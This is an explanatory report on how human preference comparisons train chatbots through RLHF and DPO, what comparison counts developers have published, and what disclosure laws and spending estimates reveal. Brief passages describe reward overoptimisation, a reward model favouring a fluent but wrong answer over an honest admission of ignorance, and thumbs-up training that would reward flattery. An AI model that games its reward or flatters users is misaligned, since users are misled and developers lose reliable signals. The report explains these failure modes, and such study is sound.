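# How many human comparisons shape a chatbot, and how precisely they can shape it

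## How human comparisons train a chatbot

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a large neural network that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Developers build it in two broad stages: pretraining, which gives the network its command of language and most of its knowledge of the world, and post-training, which teaches it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline certain requests. In part of post-training, a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This choice is called a comparison, or preference judgement. Training on comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. How many comparisons an assistant needs, and how finely they can shape it, depend on how training uses each comparison.

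### Pretraining and demonstrations

Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in a vast body of text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with a sentence that breaks off before saying which way a woman turned instead of left. The network's early predictions are close to random, but with enough text it comes to favour "right", "around" or "back".

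Training a network to predict text is not enough to make it an assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. Developers therefore have to select the kind of writing they want from everything the network could produce.

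Developers usually begin with demonstrations, example answers that the model learns to imitate. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors write these answers, and the resulting training set covered some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Meta's researchers stopped at 27,540 demonstrations (*Llama 2*, 2023). They had checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the model's own answers were often as good as their annotators' answers, so they moved the effort to comparisons. Lambert, in the *Preference Data* chapter of his textbook on RLHF, says one of the main reasons comparisons work so well is that it is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

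### From a judgement to a score

The rater's task varies a little between developers. Anthropic's raters chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Meta's raters wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, and had to choose one and rate how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

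No developer can put every answer that arises in training before a person. So it trains a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. The engineers typically take a copy of the chat model and swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number, the answer's score. The link between scores and choices is an assumption that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that RLHF papers call the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

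$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A score gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training starts from scores that predict the raters' choices badly and adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average of a loss,

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

over all the comparisons. Suppose the reward model currently puts A one point above B. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and the comparison widens the gap slightly. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the push in the other direction is nearly three times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). Judgements that contradict the current scores therefore do most of the work.

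Two properties of the formula matter for any claim about precision. First, its predictions depend only on the gap between two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point by hand, at the average score of the demonstrations. Second, the gap reflects how reliably raters choose A over B, not how much better A is. If 73 raters in 100 would pick A, the loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, whether those 73 felt strongly or barely cared. Meta tried to account for strength of preference by adding a margin to the loss for pairs that raters had graded as clearly different. Bai and colleagues also asked raters how strong their preferences were, but treated every comparison they kept as a plain yes or no.

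The probabilities can be quite accurate. When Bai and colleagues compared predicted and actual choices, a reward model for helpfulness alone was very well calibrated, and one for helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident, though accuracy fell where both answers already scored high. But the probabilities describe only the raters' clicks. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the method must also assume that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the choices recovers the signal where raters disagree.

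### From a score to a changed assistant

The last step changes the assistant itself. The model under training, now called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt; the reward model scores it; and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Over many thousands of prompts the policy $\pi$ climbs towards the maximum of

$$\text{average score} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

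The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability now and its probability under the starting model. An answer that is now eight times as probable contributes ln 8, about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 the penalty for that answer is about 0.2 points of score.

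The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared. A policy that moves too far from them can find answers that score highly but are poor, a failure known as overoptimisation. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The strength of the penalty varies greatly between training runs. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001, and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted no more than about 0.1 from the score. They thought it might be unnecessary.

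The objective has an exact solution, which depends strongly on β. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. A score advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. If training reached the optimum with β = 0.1, a preference that only 73% of raters share could become something the assistant does almost every time.

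The same solution opens a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation backwards, so that the score becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score gaps between answers to one prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

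$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Each comparison now acts on the assistant directly, raising the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the starting model in the denominators does the work of the KL penalty.

Developers combine the two routes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot characters that Meta deployed on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between July 2024 and April 2025. Meta trained each version to imitate selected answers, then used DPO on a small set of comparisons to patch urgent safety and style problems, and then applied reinforcement learning against a Bradley–Terry reward model with a KL penalty. The algorithms are newer than InstructGPT's, but the steps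 follow recognisably the same order.

### Why a small number reaches far

Raters compare only a tiny fraction of the answers that shape the policy. Bai and colleagues trained their policy on 137,000 prompts from the conversations they had collected and 369,000 written by a language model. Raters never judged answers to the model-written prompts, and even for the collected prompts, the policy wrote new answers that only the reward model scored. Comparisons influence this training through generalisation, because each one changes the reward model's parameters, which determine the score of every other answer.

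This works as well as it does because the reward model starts with knowledge from earlier training. Meta's researchers began from a chat model's parameters so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. A few thousand comparisons would hardly be enough to teach a model what a rhyme or a threat is, but they only have to change how much such things affect the score. The effect also extends beyond the topics that raters saw. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages.

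Reward models can also predict the choices of people they weren't trained on, at least within one hired workforce. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% they achieved for the raters they had learned from. Random guessing would give 50%. The test didn't measure how well the models predict the choices of people who would never have been hired for the work.

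Errors generalise by the same mechanism. In one of Anthropic's test items, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know, while the other reply is fluent, detailed and subtly wrong. The reward model scored the wrong reply much higher. Bai and colleagues suspected that the example was unlike the reward model's training data, since a person had written the reply and the model had been trained only on text from models.

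### Why comparisons go stale

Comparisons can become outdated because raters judge answers from the current chatbot, and training then changes it. *Llama 2* reports that reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" if the reward model is not trained on the new kind of answer. Meta's team therefore gathered comparisons in weekly batches and collected new ones from the latest version of the chatbot before each round of tuning.

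Nie's team found that their reward model of 23 September 2024 picked the rater's choice in 72.5% of pairs from the batch it had just trained on, but in only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% of pairs from the October, November and December batches. For pairs from live chats between raters and the characters, the rate fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51.3%, which is no better than guessing. Some of this gap is the usual difference between data a model has trained on and data it hasn't, and some may reflect changes in the product. The reward model trained only on old comparisons had become outdated, but those comparisons still had some value. The December reward model, which trained on every batch, scored 74.2% on both the September and December pairs.

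A cleaner test holds the number of comparisons fixed. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their first model. They trained another on the same number, split equally among answers from the first model, answers from best-of-N sampling (drawing N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest), and answers from policies updated roughly weekly. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, and since the totals matched, the gain came from the source of the answers.

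*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers need not lead to the best policy. If a reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, the best fit to the answers in its data is generally not the best fit to the answers the policy writes later. The paper's remedy reuses the existing comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chat without new labels. Collecting new comparisons is a more direct solution, but it is expensive. Lambert's rule of thumb is that comparisons should come from the current family of models, though not necessarily from the latest version. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes reward-model training as a recurring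 part of the process instead of a single preparatory step.

### Other feedback that shapes an assistant

Chatbots also learn from several other signals, which a count of human comparisons leaves out. The most visible is the user rating, which is a thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers, from someone using the product. Anthropic's account of how it trains Claude lists user-submitted feedback among its data sources. User ratings are plentiful, but users give them without instructions and only when they choose to. Nie and colleagues found that users tended to skip the thumbs up after a clarifying question and to give it after a concrete answer or at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. A model trained to maximize predicted thumbs up would learn to be wordy and to flatter. The team kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning and used them only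 to help choose which answers the next version should imitate.

In AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater and makes comparisons at far lower cost. Rafailov and colleagues describe a version that people still steer by writing principles that say what to look for. A language model labels the answers accordingly, so a page of text can guide a very large number of comparisons. Anthropic says it trains Claude to follow principles using a method called Constitutional AI, alongside prepared examples and human ratings.

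A program can judge some answers without anyone's opinion, by checking whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct or, in Lambert's example, whether every sentence of a poem about a goldfish begins with the letter g. The correct answer becomes the chosen one and the incorrect answer the rejected one. Developers do not publish how much of their data comes from each source. OpenAI says it uses material from users, human trainers and researchers, and a growing amount of synthetic data, but gives no figures. Lambert says the balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models is unknown.

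### What a count counts

Even when two published totals count only human judgements, they may use different units. InstructGPT's reward model had a training set of 33,000 prompts, and for each prompt a rater ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The training set could therefore contain anywhere from about 200,000 to about 1.2 million comparisons.

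Counting every pair in a ranking as a separate comparison would overstate how much information the data contain, because comparisons from one ranking are correlated. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Nine answers form 36 pairs but can be ordered in only 362,880 ways, about as many as 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no judgements could distinguish. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate, a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fit the training examples at the expense of new ones. They therefore had to process each prompt's comparisons as one unit.

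The number of conversations also differs from the number of comparisons, since one of Anthropic's conversations typically held about four comparisons. A score from 1 to 5 for a single answer becomes a comparison only when someone pairs that answer with another to the same prompt. Prompts for policy training, of which InstructGPT had 31,000, contain no human judgement, so they don't add to the count of comparisons.

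Developers also differ in which comparisons they discard. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, while Meta gave such near-ties their own grade. When three raters judged the same pair, Nie and colleagues could include it in the training set three times, with contradictory labels if the raters disagreed, include it once with a label drawn at random, or include it only if all three agreed.

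## Numbers of comparisons that developers have published

Between 2017 and 2023, several developers published how many comparisons they had used. Most of the precise figures since then are for openly released models, and another model usually made the comparisons used to train them. The units vary so much that a figure is of little use without its unit, who or what made the comparisons, and how the developer used the results.

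### Human comparisons up to 2023

The earliest counts are small, partly because each set of comparisons trained a single behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips a second or two long and asked which came closer to a stated goal. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers. The team used 700 answers per task for a set of standard robotics tasks and 5,500 per game for Atari games, and none of these agents handled language.

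In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts from hired raters, all for the single task of summarising text. They also released the judgements they had used for evaluation, which probably explains why Meta counted 176,625 comparisons when it reused the release three years later.

InstructGPT was the first of these systems to cover general requests and to reach customers. OpenAI made it the default model of its programming interface in January 2022. About four-fifths of its 33,000 ranked prompts came from customers and the rest from the contractors themselves. The range of 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs is only a reconstruction. No similar range can be worked out for ChatGPT, because OpenAI's launch announcement of November 2022 gave no numbers and said only that trainers ranked answers,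 much as they had for InstructGPT.

Anthropic's assistant of 2022 has the best-documented count of the period. Bai and colleagues list their comparisons by purpose and by the kind of model that wrote the answers:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |
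| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

The comparisons total 162,000. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the assistant had to learn to prefer the other one. Workers made the 22,000 comparisons of answers from RLHF-trained policies over about five weeks, or about 4,400 a week.

Hundreds of thousands of comparisons can reflect the habits of a few dozen people. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data collected by then. The team kept the workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, and later hired more through Upwork, a freelancing site.

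The largest count that any major developer has published for comparisons made by its own raters is 1,418,091, which Meta reported for Llama 2 in 2023. The report's table of preference data gives a total of about 2.9 million, but about 1.5 million of those comparisons came from public data sets. More than a million of these came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where the "preferred" answer is the one with more votes. Another 75,000 came from votes on Reddit, and 33,000 were synthetic. Anthropic's released data contributed about 166,000, close to the 162,000 that Bai and colleagues describe. The total from hired raters alone is closer to 1.8 million.

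Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from all of Meta's own helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the rest. Meta had used the public datasets to train its first reward models while it collected its own data, and kept them because it saw no harm from them. The better figure for how many human judgements shaped Llama 2 is therefore 1.4 million.

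### How AI feedback replaced part of the work

A few months after its first assistant, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model to make the harmlessness comparisons.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Training on the rewritten answers produces a better-behaved starting model for the second stage, which writes two answers to each such prompt. A separate language model then reads both answers, labelled "A" and "B", and a question based on one of 16 principles drawn at random, such as which answer is less harmful. The researchers record the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B".

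Those probabilities become the training target, so an AI comparison can carry more detail than a single human rater's choice of A or B. If the judging model puts 80% on answer A, the reward model learns to predict 80%. The extra detail is not always trustworthy. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers had to restrict them to between 40% and 60% to get stable behaviour.

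The final reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so people supplied about 43% of the total. The AI comparisons replaced 44,000 human comparisons for harmlessness and were about four times as numerous. People still influenced harmlessness by writing the principles and about 42,000 of the prompts, while a model wrote the other 140,000 prompts.

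The paper is the clearest published case of a developer replacing human judgements with a model's, and it makes later totals harder to interpret. When a developer reports "300,000 comparisons" after 2022, people may have made all of them, half of them or none, with a model judging the rest using a page of written principles.

### Recipes published since 2024

OpenAI had already stopped publishing these numbers by then. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it declined to describe how it had built its data sets or trained the model, citing competition and safety. Meta reduced its disclosures more gradually. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has a table of human preference data much like the one for Llama 2, but it gives percentages instead of counts and omits the total. About 82% of the comparisons concerned general conversation in English, and about 7% concerned code.

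Developers withhold these numbers partly because of competition, and perhaps also because of contracts. Lambert notes that data vendors' standard terms often forbid buyers to release the data they buy. He also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

NVIDIA used about 20,000 human-annotated examples to post-train Nemotron-4 340B, a large and capable model for its time, released in June 2024. Half were demonstrations, and half came from HelpSteer2, a data set in which annotators scored pairs of answers. Models generated more than 98% of the post-training data. That figure includes demonstrations as well as comparisons, so it is not directly comparable with the 57% in *Constitutional AI*, which covers only comparisons.

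The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, contains a little over 40,000 pairs on general topics, science, programming and languages other than English. Hired human raters made all the judgements, several for each pair, so the number of individual judgements is a few times larger. Lambert counts the HelpSteer series as the largest human preference data recently released for models, but HelpSteer3-Preference is only about a thirty-fifth the size of what Meta collected for Llama 2. For Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, NVIDIA trained its reward model on HelpSteer3, choices made by volunteer visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site, and synthetic pairs about safety.

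Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle that releases its training data along with its models, gets nearly all of its comparisons from AI. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used about 270,000 preference pairs for its 8-billion-parameter model and about 335,000 for its 70-billion-parameter model. Several models wrote answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed the instructions. These scores determined which answer in each pair was labelled as preferred.

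For OLMo 3, in November 2025, Ai2 created many pairs without a judge. It labeled an answer from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family as chosen and one from a very small Qwen3 model as rejected, assuming that the larger model's answer would usually be better. The resulting sets contain roughly 200,000 pairs per model. Pairs labeled this way enter the training formula exactly as a rater's choices would, but their labels are based on model size, and no person or model needs to have read both answers.

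DeepSeek gave unusually specific counts for DeepSeek-R1 in the version of its report published in *Nature* in 2025. To train the helpfulness reward model, the company had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge pairs of answers. It asked for each verdict four times and shuffled which answer came first, because model judges tend to favour a position. It kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear average difference. A further 106,000 prompts had answers labelled safe or unsafe one at a time, so they don't count as comparisons. R1's gains in mathematics and programming came from a different training signal, provided by programs that checked the results. For DeepSeek-V3.2, at the end of 2025, the company described a model that judges open-ended answers against criteria written for each prompt, but gave no count.

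Other Chinese developers disclose the type of feedback they used but mostly leave out the amount. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) is an exception and gives a figure of about 150,000 pairs for its DPO stage. Alibaba chose the better answer in each pair by running code and matching known answers, with some human and automated review. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model trained on human preference data but doesn't give the amount of data. *Kimi K2* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes a model that was first trained as a judge on a mixture of open and in-house preference data of unstated size, and then compared its own answers against written criteria. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from Zhipu AI, describes combining a reward model trained on human preferences with AI feedback and fixed rules. It mentions about 5,000 prompts for this stage, but not the number of comparisons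 or how many were made by people rather than models.

Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that needs no preference data. Programs rewarded the model for correct answers, proper format, suitable length and use of the user's language. However, the larger Magistral model started from Mistral Medium 3, which had already been instruction-tuned, and the report gives no comparison count for that stage.

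The largest published numbers come from projects to build reward models, whose totals were not limited by the supply of paid raters. Alibaba's *WorldPM* (2025) drew 15 million pairs from votes on public forums. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People carefully checked a small part, and language models extended the labelling to the rest. Meta's total of 1.4 million is much smaller, but it may well reflect far more human attention to chatbot answers.

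The table below gathers the main counts. "Pairs" means that one answer is marked as better than another, whoever or whatever decided it.

| Year | System or data set | Number | Unit | Who judged | Deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 per game | Pairs of video clips | Mostly contractors | No |
| 2020 | Summariser of Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | Pairs of summaries | Hired raters | No |
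| 2022 | InstructGPT | 33,000 (about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs) | Prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers | About 40 contractors | Yes, to OpenAI's customers |
| 2022 | Assistant of Bai and colleagues | 162,000 | Pairs | Online workers | No, research model |
| 2022 | *Constitutional AI* | 135,296 and 182,831 | Pairs | People (helpfulness) and a model (harmlessness) | No, research model |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 1,418,091, plus about 1.5 million public | Pairs | Meta's annotators; public sets mixed | Yes, open release |
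| 2024 | Nemotron-4 340B | About 10,000 | Scored items from HelpSteer2 | Hired annotators | Yes, open release |
| 2024 | Tulu 3 | About 270,000 and 335,000 | Pairs | GPT-4o | Yes, open release |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 | About 150,000 | Pairs for DPO | Automatic checks, some human review | Yes |
| 2025 | HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 40,000 | Pairs, several judgements each | Hired annotators | Data set, used for Nemotron |
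| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 66,000 | Pairs for helpfulness | DeepSeek-V3 | Yes |
| 2025 | OLMo 3 | Roughly 200,000 per model | Pairs | Largely the size of the model that answered | Yes, open release |
| 2025 | WorldPM | 15 million | Pairs derived from votes | Forum users | Reward model only |

The human counts peak with Llama 2 in 2023, and the later entries with hundreds of thousands of pairs or more rely on models, automatic checks or forum votes. This does not show that the industry as a whole now uses fewer human comparisons, because the developers with the largest budgets have dropped out of the table and those still in it have the strongest reason to economise. Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of human data, because collecting human data well is slow and expensive.

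### What California's law has brought out

A California law now requires developers to publish something close to the missing number. Under Assembly Bill 2013, enacted in September 2024, developers of generative AI must post documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026 and again before each new release or substantial change. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a copy of the law in the online archive AGORA, lists 12 items for the documentation. One is the number of data points in the data sets, which developers may give "in general ranges" and may estimate for data sets that keep changing. Another is the types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels.

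The law covers comparisons because it defines training to include fine-tuning. But it doesn't define a data point, which could be a word fragment, a document or a rater's choice, and it doesn't require a separate figure for human feedback. A developer can therefore add everything together and report one range for the total. A 2025 bill, recorded in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), re-enacted the section with the same wording on data points.

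*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how legislators loosened the bill as a concession to opponents, who argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets and hinder competition. Legislators first reduced the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary", and later relaxed the count to general ranges. The law firm Davis+Gilbert points out that the law also names no penalty of its own for failing to comply.

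OpenAI used that latitude to publish a brief statement, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which puts the size of its data at "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video. A token is a word or piece of a word, or the equivalent for other media. The statement refers to human feedback only indirectly, by mentioning human trainers. According to Shen and colleagues, Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative products, from advertising to Gemini.

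Anthropic's statement is longer and, according to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. Human preference data is the relevant category, but the statement gives no separate size for it, only "billions of tokens" for all the data combined. Johnston thinks this figure is too low by four to six orders of magnitude, and points out that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

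Anthropic has since given a better figure in a summary for European regulators, discussed below. It put the training text for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens, or over ten thousand billion. "Billions" is therefore true but very imprecise, and a count of comparisons that imprecise would be useless.

Smaller firms don't disclose much more, though Inflection AI comes closer to a usable figure by estimating examples as well as bytes. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) estimates the company's data at 4 to 5 petabytes and says each data set may supply "thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples". It also mentions labels for qualities such as friendly or repetitive, which sound like human or AI feedback on answers. Inflection doesn't explain who or what applied the labels, how many there are, or whether any of them compare two answers. The range of examples is consistent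 with the preference sets other developers have published, but it is just as consistent with almost any other fine-tuning data.

The law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), expected other developers to follow the example of OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements, so more detailed statements are unlikely unless a court or regulator requires them. xAI, the maker of Grok, instead sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and forces companies to give up trade secrets.

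### European summaries and the Stanford index

The European Union asks a similar question, but the answers are even less useful for counting comparisons. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

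Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, selects the highest size range and includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text. Preference data of some kind was therefore still used to train a leading assistant in July 2026, though it is unclear whether people or models expressed the preferences. The summary also lists user feedback and employees' use of internal models as possible sources of training data.

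The box gives little information about how many comparisons Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5. If one comparison, with its prompt and both answers, takes up roughly 1,000 tokens, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons come to 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.014% of 10 trillion. Anthropic could have used a hundred times as many as Meta, or none from human raters, and would have ticked the same box.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't mention preference data. It refers to human-generated text, and to data that OpenAI and its vendors create to improve the model at particular tasks, including work by experienced professionals that represents real office tasks. These data could include demonstrations, test problems, comparisons or all three. OpenAI also used several of its earlier GPT-5 models to produce synthetic data. The summary gives no amounts for any of these kinds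 of data.

Outside evaluators have noticed that these documents are thin. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project by researchers in Dublin, found 80 such summaries and graded most of them. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both. Small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus received the best marks, which suggests that the template allows fuller answers than the large companies give. The project's lists contain no summaries for Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi or Zhipu's GLM models.

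Asking developers directly has not produced the numbers either. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models sent developers a long list of questions for its transparency index. Its *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic declined to disclose the size of its training data, calling it proprietary. Anthropic said only that new data made by people comes from internal teams and a variety of outside vendors. The report also quotes Anthropic as saying that it engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so human comparisons were still part of its process for the Claude 4 models of 2025, though their number is unknown.

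None of these statements gives a separate figure for human feedback. Of the companies discussed here, only Anthropic names preference data as a category, and it does so in both its Californian and European documents.

### How far the counts reach

The published figures suggest that developers used roughly 100,000 to a little over a million human comparisons for each general-purpose assistant up to 2023. This range is based on three systems from three companies. Anthropic's was a research model, InstructGPT's total is uncertain by a factor of six, and only Meta published an exact count for an assistant that it released. Still, the three figures are close enough that a claim of a few thousand comparisons, or of a hundred million, for an assistant of that period would need strong evidence.

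The figures also measure slightly different things, since Anthropic's total leaves out the weakest preferences, while Meta's includes every comparison it collected. Developers can also buy many more comparisons than they use. Lambert expects teams to discard more of the early batches in a contract than of the later ones, and thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached a final model.

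Extending the trend past 2023 would be guesswork, because there are good reasons to expect both smaller and larger counts. AI feedback and automatic checks now do work that raters used to do, and Nemotron-4, a capable model, needed only about 10,000 human-annotated items for its reward model. But the largest companies can afford far more raters than they could in 2022, and their products collect choices from users every day. There is no known public count of human comparisons for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or any other leading assistant of 2026. Any figure for one of them is an estimate, usually based on spending, workforce size or a leaked document.

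## Estimates from spending, workforces and user ratings

When a developer keeps its number of comparisons private, outsiders can estimate it from how much the developer spends on them, how many hours its raters work, or, for user ratings, how many people use the product. Each estimate needs several inputs, and journalists or people in the industry have reported only some of them. Outsiders have to assume the rest, and their assumptions can easily change the answer by a factor of ten.

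### What Meta's money could buy

Meta did not say how many comparisons it used for its Llama 3 models. In 2024, Lambert estimated in his newsletter Interconnects that Meta had likely spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for Llama 3.1. His estimate covers only the final model and may leave out a lot of experimentation and evaluation.

Estimating the number of comparisons from spending requires a price per comparison, and none appears to be public. Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and a typical one might run for six weeks, but doesn't say how many comparisons a contract buys. At an assumed price of $5 to $10 per comparison, Meta's spending would have bought between 1 million comparisons ($10 million at $10 each) and 4 million ($20 million at $5 each).

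Wages offer a rough check on the assumed price. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article on the data industry, reports that Surge AI, one of the largest data vendors, paid its workers around $30 an hour. Vendors add their own charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Mercor, a rival, paid about 70% of its first client's fee to the engineer it had supplied and kept the rest. If a vendor of comparisons kept the same share, an hour of a $30 rater's time would cost the developer about $43. The rater would then have 7 minutes per comparison at a price of $5, or 14 minutes at $10. Those are believable times for reading two long answers carefully and checking a fact or two. If a comparison took only 2 minutes, the price would fall to about $1.40, and Meta's money would have bought 7 to 14 million comparisons.

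Specialists cost far more. Fast Company Middle East found Mercor advertising for legal experts at $90 to $120 an hour and for general practitioners in Ireland at $160 to $185. With the same assumed markup, a 15-minute comparison by a doctor would cost the developer around $60. The price of $5 to $10 therefore applies to comparisons of ordinary conversation, and the same money would buy far fewer medical comparisons.

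A more serious weakness is that the calculation is partly circular. Lambert based his estimate on the Llama 2 numbers and on rumours. Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost 10 to 20 million dollars at 7 to 14 dollars each, a price close to the one assumed here. If he multiplied a count by roughly that price, dividing his estimate by a similar price only recovers the count. The result of 1 to 4 million is therefore weak evidence that Meta used more comparisons for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 2.

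Some independent evidence suggests that the number was large. Lambert counts six rounds of preference data for Llama 3.1, against five for Llama 2. He quotes Thomas Scialom, who led the alignment work on Llama 3, as saying that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences rather than written demonstrations. Lambert had often repeated a rule of thumb of 10,000 good demonstrations and 100,000 comparisons, but by 2024 he thought the scale of the work behind it looked outdated.

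### Why a billion dollars may buy few comparisons

Reported budgets have since grown much larger. The chief executive of Labelbox, a company that sells training data, says each leading laboratory spends more than $1 billion a year on data. He benefits if the market looks large, so it helps to compare his figure with vendors' revenue. According to *Feeding the machine*, Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million. Five laboratories each spending a billion dollars would spend more than two and a half times those vendors' combined revenue that year. That would require rapid growth, many other sellers, or both. Rapid growth is plausible, since Mercor says it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

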